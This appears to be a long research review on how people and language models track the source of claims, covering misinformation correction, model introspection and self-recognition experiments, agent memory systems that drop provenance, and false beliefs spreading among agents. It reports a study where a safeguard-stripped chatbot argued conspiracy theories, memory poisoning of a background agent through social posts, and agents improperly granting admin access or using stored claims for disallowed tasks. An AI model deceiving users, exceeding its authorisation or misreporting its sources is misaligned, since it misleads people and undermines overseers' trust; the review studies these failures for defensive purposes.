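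Warning people about a particular false claim before they meet it is rarely possible. *Inoculation* instead tries to prepare them for misleading arguments in general. Like a vaccine, it exposes people to a weakened form of a misleading argument, together with its refutation, so that they can resist a stronger one later. Buczel and colleagues describe a study in which Cook and colleagues explained how the tobacco industry had used misleading arguments, then showed people an article that gave a lone dissenter the same weight as the consensus of climate scientists. The explanation neutralised the article's effect.

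Buczel and colleagues inoculated about half their participants before the stories. These people read a warning and then a fictional debate about banning a food ingredient, which independent teams later found to be safe. They rated whether the ingredient should be banned and got feedback on how much the false claim had influenced them. Then they read about real examples of misinformation and why people keep relying on it.

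Inoculation made the source of the correction matter. When the denial came from a credible person, such as the anti-doping director, inoculated participants relied on the accusation much less than uninoculated participants did, and inoculation accounted for about 21% of the variation in answers. It accounted for 4% when the corrector was honest but uninformed, and had no reliable effect when the corrector was informed but biased. Inoculated participants treated a denial from a biased source, such as the footballer's manager, as if there had been no denial.

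When the correctors were most credible, inoculated people blamed the retracted cause about as often as they did in stories that never mentioned it, so the continued influence may have disappeared. But they also blamed that cause less often than uninoculated people did in the stories that never mentioned it, so some of the benefit must be a general reluctance to name a cause. The instructions had told them to be careful not to be misinformed, which they could easily follow by answering cautiously.

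The session took about half an hour, so it can't show how long the effect lasts. Inoculation against ordinary persuasion has lasted weeks or months in some studies. Intervening after people have heard the claim is probably better, where possible. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* found that interventions before and after a false claim both reduced reliance on it, and that the later ones worked better.

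### Correcting people whom a chatbot misled

The largest recent success used a conversation. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, 1,092 people then talked with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The model argued to some people that the theory was true, with no restriction on inventing evidence, and to the others that it was false.

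The people the chatbot had misled then learned that it might have lied to them, and talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. On average, the misleading conversation raised belief by 13.6 points and the correction lowered it by 19.2, to 5.8 points below where people had started. In the second experiment, which used the standard GPT-4o, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 below the starting level. One participant's belief in that experiment that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour started at 49, rose to 99 after the misleading conversation, and fell to 10 after the correction.

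At first sight this contradicts the research on continued influence, since the correction more than reversed the false claims' effect. But the starting level is a generous benchmark. The second conversation also gave people arguments against the theory, and such arguments lower belief even in people whom nobody has misled. In the first experiment, people who heard only the case against the theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level. If they provide the baseline $N$ in the influence index, then

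$$\frac{R-N}{M-N} = \frac{-5.8-(-12.1)}{13.6-(-12.1)} \approx 0.25,$$

so about a quarter of the misleading conversation's influence would remain. The same calculation gives 0.39 for the second experiment. If the baseline is instead the starting level, the index for the first experiment is −0.43, which indicates overcorrection. The positive figures are rough, because the chatbot that argued against the theory from the start could make any case it liked, while the correcting one concentrated on particular false claims. A cleaner test would give the same rebuttal to people who had never heard the misleading case.

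The studies also measure different outcomes. Costello and colleagues asked people directly how likely the theory was to be true, minutes after a chatbot had told them which claims were false, whereas the warehouse experiments use inference questions. Someone who now rates the aircraft theory at 10 might still bring it up when a neighbour asks why the sky looks hazy.

A later experiment in the same paper suggests that people's stated belief in a claim does not fully predict what they do with it. When four newer models argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for a theory increased that share by less than 9 points with three of the models, even though those three raised belief about as effectively as they lowered it. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories when told to argue for them, and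 the share fell.

The correction also combined several remedies, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. It revealed that the source had lied, restated each false claim beside its rebuttal, could offer other explanations (the trails are condensation from jet engines), and responded to the person's own objections. The false beliefs were also only minutes old, so people had had little time to draw further conclusions from them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had earlier found that conversations arguing against people's existing conspiracy beliefs still had an effect two months later, so corrections of this kind can last. Asking inference questions after a similar delay would show whether the retracted claims still influence people's reasoning.

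## How models tell their own words from other people's

People have to infer where a memory came from, but a language model can often tell who supplied a word by checking the role marker on the message that contains it. Models still misattribute words, including ones they produced earlier in the same conversation.

Suppose the conference agent's window contains the manager's figure of 50,000 and the agent's own earlier guess of 40,000. If a colleague asks who supplied the 50,000, the agent has to *name* the source. When it prices the venues, it should *weight* the manager's figure more heavily than its own guess. If the colleague asks what the shortlist was based on, the agent should *report* that the manager's figure determined the shortlist. An agent may do one of these well and another badly, for example by naming the manager correctly but planning from its own guess. Reporting is the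 hardest to check against the text, because it depends on what the agent would have suggested without the figure, which no message records.

### Role markers, style and stored activations

Role markers are the most explicit clue to who wrote a message, but many models make little use of them. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 25 open-weight models the same neutral text in a message from the assistant, the user or the system (which carries the developer's instructions). They compared the models' *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes for each word or piece of a word. In 13 models, the activations for the assistant's version were distinct from those for the other two. When asked who wrote the message, only seven models answered "you" clearly more often for the assistant's version, and all seven were among the 13.

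The researchers then edited this internal mark in six of the seven models. When they replaced a small part of the activations with the values that the same text produced as a user message, the models almost entirely stopped claiming the text as their own. The opposite edit made them claim a user's message as their own, though the effect was weak in some models. The models could still report the last number in the message, so the edits had not simply garbled it.

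Because the researchers had written all the texts, this experiment tests whether models can read a label, not whether they can recognise their own writing. A developer can put any words into an assistant message, which engineers call *prefilling*. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested whether frontier models notice this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked questions such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters, kept the ones it always answered the same way, and inserted text that favoured the other option. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never said that its own text had been inserted. Stronger prompting raised detection to 95% for inserted reasoning. But models that only had to continue a conversation almost never mentioned that someone had replaced an earlier reply.

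Style was a major clue to who had written a text. Claude models detected inserted reasoning much more often after a different model had rephrased it. Some models also used less sensible clues. GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to claim a programming attempt as their own if it had succeeded, and Opus 4.5 sometimes relied on hidden formatting tags left by the test software.

A model also has evidence that a reader of the transcript lacks. As it processes text, it stores some of its activations in a *key-value cache*, which it uses when producing later words. The cache records each word's position and can contain traces of what the model was about to produce.

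### Recognising self-generated words after a delay

A role marker is less useful when a model has repeated somebody else's word. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a test of human reality monitoring to create this situation. In some trials, the model received two words and had to repeat the second, while in others it received one word and had to come up with the second itself. The second word appeared in the model's reply either way, so the model had to check whether the user's message had contained it first. The researchers tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, but no frontier models.

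When the source question came immediately, all six models correctly identified every self-generated word. Their accuracy on supplied words ranged from chance to 100%. The perfect score on self-generated words doesn't by itself show that the models could tell the two sources apart, because a model that always answered "self-generated" would get the same score.

Many errors on words the user supplied began when the model misread the word and repeated a different one. Gemma 3 12B did this in 63% of trials when it had to complete every step in a single reply. It was arguably reasonable for the model to call these words self-generated, since it had replaced the user's word with its own. Most models were nearly always right about the source of words they repeated correctly. But when the steps were spread over several messages, Gemma 3 12B misread only 10% of the words, yet it identified the source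 of only 54% of those it repeated correctly.

In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before answering any source questions.

| Delayed test | Self-generated words | Supplied words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| Feedback after each answer | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |

The 38% without feedback reflects both poor memory and a bias towards answering "supplied", so it doesn't by itself show that the models had forgotten which words were their own. One version of Gemma 3 27B got every self-generated word wrong in 376 of 400 runs. To separate bias from memory, Ranjan and colleagues used a signal detection measure, $d'$, which is 0 when a model cannot tell the sources apart. It was close to 0 for most models. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a $d'$ of 2.0 after 10 pairs, which corresponds to about 84% correct for a model with no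 bias. People also tend to mistake their own words for supplied ones in this kind of task, but their accuracy is well above chance.

Feedback removed the gap between the models' own words and supplied words without improving the average. Llama 3.3 became slightly better at telling them apart, while Gemma 3 12B systematically gave the wrong answer ($d' = -0.95$ after 10 pairs). A model with no information about the source could not be wrong so consistently, so Gemma must have kept some of that information but reversed the labels. Feedback also more than tripled the odds of misreading a supplied word. But misreading doesn't explain the poor scores, because the models correctly identified the source of only 53% of the supplied words they had repeated correctly.

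The delayed results are harder to interpret because the researchers left the context window at their software's default length. If a conversation exceeded that length, the earliest pairs may have dropped out, and the model would have had to guess. Its errors on those pairs would then come from losing the items, not from misjudging their source.

### A word that the model did not choose

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), a study from Anthropic, tested whether models use their stored activations to recognise their own words. The model read a sentence, such as one about a clock ticking on a wall, and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 typically answered that the word was an accident.

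Lindsey then repeated the conversation, but added a pattern representing bread to the model's activations for the sentence before the inserted reply. He obtained this pattern by recording the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracting its average activations for other words. The model now accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the reply, while the model processed the question about it, did not have a similar effect, so a general tendency to agree whenever the pattern is present can't explain the result.

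The experiment used 50 pairs of sentences and words. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other Claude models. It depended on adding the pattern at the right strength and in a narrow range of layers. Lindsey describes such abilities as highly unreliable. His best-known figure, a success rate of about 20%, comes from a separate test in which Opus 4.1 had to detect and name a concept he had added to its activations.

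G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar effect in Llama 3.1 70B using activations from real prompts. They asked the model to think of a food and describe it, and then to report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. When they prefilled "Haggis is", the model correctly reported the prefill, but it stopped doing so when they replaced the cached activations for the question with those for a request to describe haggis. When the model had freely chosen a food other than haggis, the haggis activations made it report that its own answer was prefilled.

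These replacements worked even after the model had finished its answer. The model must therefore make the comparison when it gives its verdict, much as people judge a memory's source when they retrieve it. G. and Lindsey also found that models are more certain about the next word when continuing their own text than another model's. This implicit recognition depends partly on how surprising the text is, but the activations that changed the explicit verdict were not among those that track surprise.

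Both experiments show that models check a reply against activations from earlier text, but not that those activations record an intention. Replacing the activations may also change the model's representation of the question, and an answer about pizza would look out of place after a request to describe haggis. Lindsey checked whether the model could still repeat the original sentence, which makes this explanation less likely for the bread experiment but doesn't rule it out.

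Later work suggests that models can only partly report changes to their activations. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added concepts to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The model's apparent accuracy of up to 97% in detecting them on a yes-or-no question may have reflected a bias towards "yes", because the same change made it equally more inclined to answer "yes" when asked whether humans can breathe underwater. Lindsey had run this kind of control on his models and found no such bias. The Llama model did have some information about the change, because it could identify with up to 88% accuracy which of ten sentences the researchers had altered, where guessing would give 10%. This worked only for changes to early layers.

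Whether a model reports changes to its context also depends on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added concepts to the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and it reported only 0.3% of them. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, with hardly any more false alarms. A model's denial that anything has changed is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the information. A model may also notice a change without identifying it correctly, since *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that different circuits handle the two.

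### Weighting a source and reporting its influence

A model that can identify a source may still give it the wrong weight. Most evidence on weighting concerns conflicting instructions rather than conflicting facts. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on conflicting instructions, varying each instruction's position, role and label separately. When a policy placed first in the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model followed the later lines in most conflicts, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models, when they acted, mostly followed the policy. So the system role alone doesn't guarantee a message's influence, and a developer can't assume that two models will rank the same sources the same way.

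To test whether a model can report which source influenced its answer, an experimenter needs to know what the model would have answered without that source. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked models questions with and without a user's suggested answer. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in four attempts when it was absent. They counted it as non-influential if the model did not adopt it, or gave the same answer in at least three of four attempts without it. The models also had to end each answer by stating what information they had relied on.

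Nine of the eleven frontier models credited an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. The other two credited influential suggestions more often, but also credited suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions and 65% of non-influential ones, so a credit from it was little evidence that a suggestion had influenced it. GPT-5.5 credited 55% and 23%. The researchers scored both kinds of error with *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of non-influential ones that it doesn't. No model scored higher than GPT-5.5, which got $(0.55 + 0.77)/2 = 0.66$, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

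Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models with a method called CREDIT. They trained each model on its own answers, rewriting only the final statement to name the suggestion if removing it would have changed the answer, and to say "none" otherwise. The models' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 before training and from 0.85 to 0.90 afterwards. When one of the models was instead trained to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, balanced accuracy reached only 0.74 in the reasoning and stayed at 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part users see.

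Simply crediting the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it could achieve much of this improvement. A harder test uses only answers that agree with the suggestion, where this rule can't separate influence from coincidence. On those answers, CREDIT raised the balanced accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.49 to 0.77. The model must therefore have learned something about when it would have given the same answer without the suggestion. It could do this by estimating how reliably it can produce the answer on its own, without detecting the suggestion's effect on its processing, and the researchers do not claim that it introspects.

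The training carried over only partly to other sources. After training on user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers, the same model also improved on claims of expertise, but not on notes in the system prompt. Training on user suggestions alone made it worse at crediting tool outputs, because it learned to credit either the user or nothing. When two sources disagreed and another AI's answer was the one that influenced the output, the trained Qwen models credited it in only 8% to 9% of cases. An agent's statement about its sources is therefore least dependable when several sources compete. Rerunning the agent with each source removed in turn is a better check, though it takes more computation.

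### Models that read each other's caches

Some systems let one model read another's key-value cache, which is faster than exchanging text but usually doesn't mark whose cache it is. In *Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026), two copies of the same model each read a private card about choosing a delivery service. One copy might be told to prioritise speed and the other reliability. One copy, the receiver, could then read its partner's cache while answering questions. Only the partner's card mentioned a surcharge on Thursdays.

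The receiver gave the correct surcharge every time, so it had received the information. But when Xu placed the partner's cache at the same positions as the receiver's own, the receiver named its partner's priority as its own in about half of its answers, as would be expected if it ignored whose priority was whose. Rewriting the partner's card in the third person, with the partner's name before the assignment, made little difference. In terms of human memory, the receiver had intact item memory but almost no source memory, as when people claim a partner's idea as their own.

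Xu then moved the partner's cache to the positions just before the receiver's own, without changing its words. The table shows how often the receiver answered three questions with the partner's priority, which is the correct answer only to the last.

| Question | Qwen3 4B, same positions | Qwen3 4B, in front | Llama 3.1 8B, same positions | Llama 3.1 8B, in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which priority were you assigned? | 49.3% | 5.0% | 49.1% | 43.4% |
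| Which priority are you using now? | 48.4% | 6.5% | 49.5% | 5.8% |
| Which priority was your partner assigned? | 17.3% | 12.8% | 41.0% | 31.5% |

Moving the cache mainly reduced the influence of the partner's priority on Qwen's answers, rather than helping Qwen sort the priorities by owner. If Qwen had sorted them, it would have named the partner's priority more often when asked about the partner, but the last row shows that it did so less often. Llama nearly stopped saying that it was using its partner's priority but still often said that it had been assigned that priority, which shows that a model can give a priority little weight and still name it as its own.

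The receiver also couldn't reliably report the confusion. When the partner's cache counted double, Qwen answered 96% of the time that it contained another participant's memory. It gave the same answer 94% of the time when Xu linked a copy of Qwen's own cache, which held nothing from another participant.

When the partner instead sent a short text message signed with its name, neither model ever claimed the partner's priority as its own assignment. Without the signature, Llama still never did so, but Qwen did in 15% of answers. The signature alone therefore does not explain why text works better. The message also came after the receiver's card and contained only a brief reflection instead of the partner's whole memory. Both models were small, and Xu built the link for the experiment, so error rates in working systems may differ. A system that shares caches should still record their owners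 outside the model, since neither the name in the cache nor the model's own report was reliable.

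## How agent memory stores lose the source of a claim

Memory systems often fail to record who made a claim, when, and how confidently. An agent that later relies on a claim stored this way resembles a person with source amnesia.

### One remark in four steps

Suppose that on 3 March the account manager writes to the conference agent, "Dana in the client's office thinks they probably have about 50,000 for now." At worst, a memory system might treat the remark like this:

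| Step | Text after the step | What the step lost |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The client has a budget of about 50,000 | Dana, the manager, "thinks", "probably", "for now" |
| Summarising | The client's budget is 50,000 | "About" |
| Merging | The client wants a venue in Leeds within its budget of 50,000 | The separate origins and dates of the two claims |
| Retrieval | The same text, next to other records | Nothing, but the search ranks it no lower for being doubtful |

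When a colleague asks for venues, the agent has a definite figure and no sign that anyone doubted it, even though each change looked like harmless tidying.

Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, found that models can lose hints that a fact is temporary when they write memory notes. "I am working at Corvida" suggests that the job may be temporary, while "I work at Corvida" does not. They gave three models pairs of statements that differed only in this way and asked for memory notes. In 210 of 381 pairs, the model turned the temporary-sounding statement into a permanent one and kept the permanent one as it was. The opposite never happened. Mem0 also removed "for now" from 91 of 128 notes, usually leaving only a date, which shows how old the claim is but not that the speaker expected it to change.

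Whether the verb form matters depends on the model that reads the note. In one test, a model could either complete a request using the remembered fact or check with the user first. GLM-5.2 went ahead without checking for 64% of notes with "works" and 40% of notes with "is working". Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller difference in the same direction, Kimi K2.6 went ahead more often with "is working", and three other models treated both forms alike.

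Extraction can also lose the claim itself. In *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026), Mem0 and a similar product called MemU wrote fewer and less informative records as conversations grew longer.

Merging can combine records that deserve different amounts of trust. *MEMOIR* (2026) describes a memory system that gives records credit for contributing to answers. When the system merges records, the new text gets the highest credit of any record in the group. If the agent had often relied on the client's preference for Leeds, merging that preference with the doubtful budget would give the budget the same credit.

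Retrieval doesn't change a record's wording, but hedges have little effect on which records it returns. Many systems convert each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and fetch the records whose embeddings are most similar to that of the request. Kwon compared sentences with the unhedged claim that Alice has admin clearance, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The sentence that Alice is "probably" an admin scored 0.91, and a confident paraphrase scored 0.90. A simple classifier could still use the embeddings to separate hedged sentences from confident ones perfectly, so they contained information about doubt that had almost no effect on the ranking.

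### Casual remarks that became flat facts

Kwon's main experiments used Mem0 and LangMem, LangChain's memory library, with an agent that controls access to resources at four levels: viewer, editor, admin and owner. When someone mentioned during small talk that Alice had "made admin last Friday", both products rewrote the remark as a standalone fact. Mem0 converted "last Friday" into a date. LangMem wrote that the promotion happened "last week", which becomes misleading within days.

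The most realistic test involves no attacker. In four constructed conversations, someone truthfully mentions that Alice has been promoted, and the conversation moves on. Alice later goes back to being a viewer. When the same conversation included this later change, both Mem0 and LangMem revised their records, and the agent made no improper grants in 16 requests. When the change happened elsewhere and the agent wasn't told, it improperly granted 69% of requests with Mem0's records and 75% with LangMem's.

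The news never reached the memory system, so a better record could only have given the agent a reason to check. Kwon did not test whether the original wording would have done so in these conversations. In a related experiment, where a single false remark about Alice entered memory, storing every message word for word protected Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the other four models granted just as many improper requests as before.

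Several of the remarks that Kwon describes as hedged contained no hedge for the products to remove. For example, "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday" is casual but expresses no doubt. Results from a third product, Zep, are clearer evidence that expressions of doubt can be lost. Zep stored the promotion as an unqualified fact for 11 of 12 people when the message began with "rumor has it", but for none of the 12 when the message used "probably".

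*When Memory Becomes Authority* tested the loss of sources on a larger scale, with 350 claims that came either from the user or from a source that gave the agent no authority to act on them, such as a third party's report. Seven models each wrote memories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one unauthorised claim was recorded as if the user had said or decided it, but on average this happened to 18% of unauthorised claims. The models kept another 8% with their status intact and left out the other 74%. When the researchers told the models to keep the claim, the share recorded as the user's rose to 56%. Adding an instruction to preserve speaker, doubt and endorsement reduced it to 10%.

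### Confident wording and named sources

Rewriting a remark can remove both its source and any words expressing doubt. Kwon tested which loss matters more by putting false claims about Alice's clearance directly into the prompts of five models, without using a memory product.

| Wording of the claim | Improper grants, lowest and highest of five models |
|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% in all five |
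| The same, attributed to a user | 47% to 81% |
| The same, attributed to the "system of record" | 81% in all five |
| Alice is "probably" an admin | 0% to 40% |
| "Rumor has it" that Alice is an admin | 0% to 40% |
| A user "thinks" that Alice is an admin | 0% in all five |
| Recorded as an admin, but never verified | 0% to 1% |

The 81% reflects the mix of requests, so the differences between rows matter more than the figure itself. Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confidently a claim is stated, not to its source. But the flat claim already had its full effect without a source, so the experiment can't show whether an official source adds weight. Attributing the claim to an ordinary user barely reduced its effect, except with Claude Haiku 4.5. The result was the same in a version with project budgets, where the models approved equally many over-budget expenses whether the inflated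 figure had no source, was attributed to a user, or was attributed to the official system.

Some hedges did not work. Four of the five models treated "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly like the unhedged claim. In a sample of their explanations, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B never mentioned the doubt when they granted a request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 18 of 19 cases and granted the request anyway. Keeping a hedge like this in the record would lead some models to mention the doubt without changing what they do.

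Labelling a record as unverified was also unreliable. In one comparison, the label cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's improper grants from 77% to 18% but left GPT-4o mini's at 77%. Kwon suggests that a warning beside a confident claim has no effect on models, and that making the claim itself tentative works better. That may be right, but small differences in wording also seem to matter. A note that a budget figure "was never reconciled" had no effect on GPT-4o mini in one experiment, while a similar note was fully effective in another.

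When the record was correct, the label also made some models refer decisions to a human unnecessarily, in up to 74% of cases. A stronger instruction not to trust the record stopped the improper grants, but only because every model then referred every decision, including those based on correct records.

Giving the agent a second source worked much better. When three models could compare the record with a staff directory, all three made every decision correctly without referring any to a human. The directory was always right, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the second source is also out of date. Telling the extracting model to keep any doubt expressed in the original remark also cut improper grants based on hearsay from 45% to 10%, and records of confident statements stayed usable.

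These scenarios were few and all constructed. The percentages describe how particular models handled particular prompts, not how often memory products cause harm. The five main models were also fairly weak by late 2026 standards. GPT-5.4, which Kwon tested separately, improperly granted only 5% of requests when the claim was hearsay.

### Conclusions without their evidence

A record can also keep a conclusion and lose the evidence behind it. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, studied this with simple arithmetic problems. In one, someone buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. The experimenter leads the model to accept that the pens cost $27, so it calculates a total of $55 instead of $46. A short note then carries either the wrong total or the prices and quantities into a new session, where the model learns that the figure for the pens was wrong, but not what it should have been.

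A model can work out the right total if its memory includes the prices and quantities, but no model can do so from the $55 alone. Four of the eight models did worse with only the $55 than with an empty memory, because they confidently gave the old total instead of declining to answer.

The other four models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, declined in both cases. But when Kwon made them fill in a field with no option to decline, they entered the inherited wrong value 72% to 100% of the time. Many tools that agents use have fields like this. A venue booking form may require a budget, for instance, and an agent that would have told a colleague "I don't know" may enter 50,000.

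Asking the note-writing model to keep the evidence and drop the conclusion largely fixed the problem. Later models recovered the right answer in 49% to 88% of cases when a weak model wrote the notes, and in all cases when a frontier model did. Padding the conclusion-only notes with filler did not help, so the improvement came from the content, not the extra length. This method works well for sums, where the evidence is short and anyone can redo the calculation. For the client's budget, which nobody can recalculate from the manager's remark, the most useful thing to keep is Dana's name, so that the agent knows whom to ask.

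### Repeated rewriting and links back to the evidence

Agents also store lessons from their own work, and many rewrite them after every task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested the effect of this rewriting with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model updated its written lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available. After ten passes through the set, it solved only 53% of them. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it solved every one. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the drop.

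The fall from 100% exaggerates the loss, because the researchers picked puzzles the model had just solved, and it would not solve all of them every time. They also ran the experiment ten times with 33 puzzles, and average accuracy still fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten passes. The rewritten lessons had lost the conditions under which they applied, and some mixed advice from unrelated puzzles. In several other tasks, keeping the records of earlier attempts worked about as well as turning them into lessons.

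Full records are long, however, and an agent can't reread all of them before each decision. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, a system that links each short lesson to a summary of the run that produced it and to the complete log of that run. The agent starts from the lessons and is instructed to open the linked files when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson, or comes from a failed run.

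The researchers first looked at 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model judge traced 52% of them to a stored item that the agent had followed. Most often the item was wrong. In one household task, the agent learned from a stored lesson that it could stop once an object was next to a lit lamp, although the log behind the lesson showed otherwise. Access to the logs would have let the agent find the mistake.

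With the links, the agent failed 4.5% of the tasks that it usually solved without memory, compared with 6.5% when it had the same lessons but no links. Its average score across eight sets of tasks rose from 87.0 to 90.2. But when rerun without memory, the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved, so chance explains many failures that might look like the fault of memory. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the links from the effect of the instruction to use them. The agent followed links in only 22% of runs on easy text-based tasks and 44% on hard ones, and stored evidence helps only when the agent looks at it.

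### Claims that pass between agents

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that periodically checks email, news and social media in the background. These checks ran in the same session as the user's chat, so the agent could read a stranger's post, save the content without its origin, and later present it to the user as its own knowledge. The researchers call this "source laundering". When they tested a January 2026 version in a simulated social network, ordinary saving moved misleading claims into long-term memory in up to 91% of cases, and the claims influenced answers in a later session in up to 76%. Both figures are the highest across several conditions.

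In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 540 invented claims through small groups of agents. One agent in each group promoted a claim (for example, that a pop group had a new member), and five others judged it for themselves. In each of ten rounds, the agents searched a simulated web, exchanged messages and updated their private memories. Agents that accepted the claim also published articles supporting it, which the others could then find.

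When asked about the claims in isolation, the ten models accepted at most 9% of them. After ten rounds, acceptance ranged from 34% to 96%, depending on the model and on who could message whom. When the promoter fell silent after five rounds, acceptance barely changed. This looks like a group belief that has outlived its source, but the promoter's articles were still online. Tests that isolated each channel, using the small model Qwen3 8B, suggest that the articles did most of the work:

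| What the agents could use | Claims accepted |
|---|---|
| Web search only | 85.0% |
| Conversation only | 27.5% |
| Private memory only | 6.6% |
| All three | 84.4% |

Acceptance was almost as high (83.1%) when only the promoter could publish. The agents could all read the same false articles, so they did not need to convince one another. Their trust was sometimes understandable, because the claims concerned things that don't exist and the web had nothing on them until the promoter wrote about them. But agents running on Qwen models also accepted 82% of impossible claims, which is much harder to excuse.

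Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, tested what happens when models read their own earlier articles. Over five rounds, four models wrote short articles about 12 facts, using a mix of accurate and false accounts as sources. From the third round, one version of each group also had its own previous articles among its sources, while the other received more of the original accounts instead.

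In the final round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when earlier articles were returned to the models, compared with 85 when they were not. But only 14 articles endorsed the claim, compared with 22, and the models used more cautious wording, such as "most community posts place the event in Houston". The differences are small, and one model, Kimi K2.6, accounts for six of the seven additional articles containing the claim. Removing the false detail from the returned articles made little difference because it was still in the original accounts.

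In Liu's experiment, the doubt survived and even grew, whereas extraction removes it. The two processes could easily combine. An article that cautiously reports a rumour still gives the next agent the full claim, and a memory system may then store that claim without the caution.

Copies also create false agreement. Suppose the odds that the client has 50,000 are 1 to 4, and Dana's remark multiplies them by 4, making them even (a probability of 50%). If three agents each write a note based on her remark, and a fourth agent treats the notes as independent, it will multiply the original odds by $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$. The odds become 16 to 1 (94%), although the notes add no evidence beyond Dana's remark. Liu recommends that search systems record which texts derive from which, so that several rewrites of one account do not count as several sources.

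### What a provenance record must contain

Wang and colleagues list what a system should save whenever it writes to memory: the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the record, the supporting evidence, how the system transformed it, the level of confidence and later changes. They also recommend separating raw observations from extracted facts, inferences and revised memories. With two additions from the experiments above, the original words and the permitted use, a record of the budget might look like this:

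| Field | Example | What it lets the agent do |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | "Dana in the client's office thinks they probably have about 50,000 for now" | Notice the doubt and the time limit |
| Speaker and route | Dana, through the account manager | Ask the right person, or discount an unreliable one |
| Dates | Said on 3 March, stored on 4 March | Judge whether the claim is out of date |
| Kind of record | Extracted from a message | Distinguish the claim from the agent's own guesses |
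| Links | The message, and the shortlist based on it | Check the evidence, avoid counting copies twice, and find what to revise after a retraction |
| History | Shortened on 4 March | See what a rewrite may have removed |
| Permitted use | May guide suggestions, may not commit money | Limit the damage if the claim is wrong |

The user's original words may be the most valuable field in a memory record. Panthi and colleagues had a model store the same facts either as free text or as records that included the user's sentence. GLM-5.2 clearly distinguished temporary-sounding facts from permanent ones when given the records, but hardly did so when given the free text. Empty fields can do harm, however. When one system displayed an unset end date as "valid until: not set", models became more confident that a temporary-sounding fact still held.

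Even a complete record can't show that a claim is true. As *Eywa* (2026) notes, provenance shows only that a source supports the claim. The record above proves that Dana named a figure, but Dana may be wrong. A record also can't restore a claim that the system never stored. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, one complete system kept only 256 of 350 claims that the user had actually made.

The model must also act on what it reads. The same benchmark gave seven models a stored claim and a task they were not allowed to use it for. They used it anyway in 50.3% of cases when the record had no source, and in 40.5% when the text mentioned the source. When the record had a separate label for the claim's authority, they used it in 5.8% of cases, or 2.7% if the text also mentioned the source. The models still completed permitted tasks about as often as before. These labels may have worked better than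 Kwon's "unverified" because they indicated what a claim could be used for, while "unverified" left the model to decide.

GPT-5.4 mini still misused 33% of the claims when given only the label. A developer who can't accept that risk has to enforce the rule outside the model, for example with a program that blocks any booking based on an unconfirmed budget. That program needs a way to trace the figure to the record it came from. Since models report their sources unreliably, the system should log which records it retrieved and link them to the actions that followed.

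## What models do with a correction they can still read

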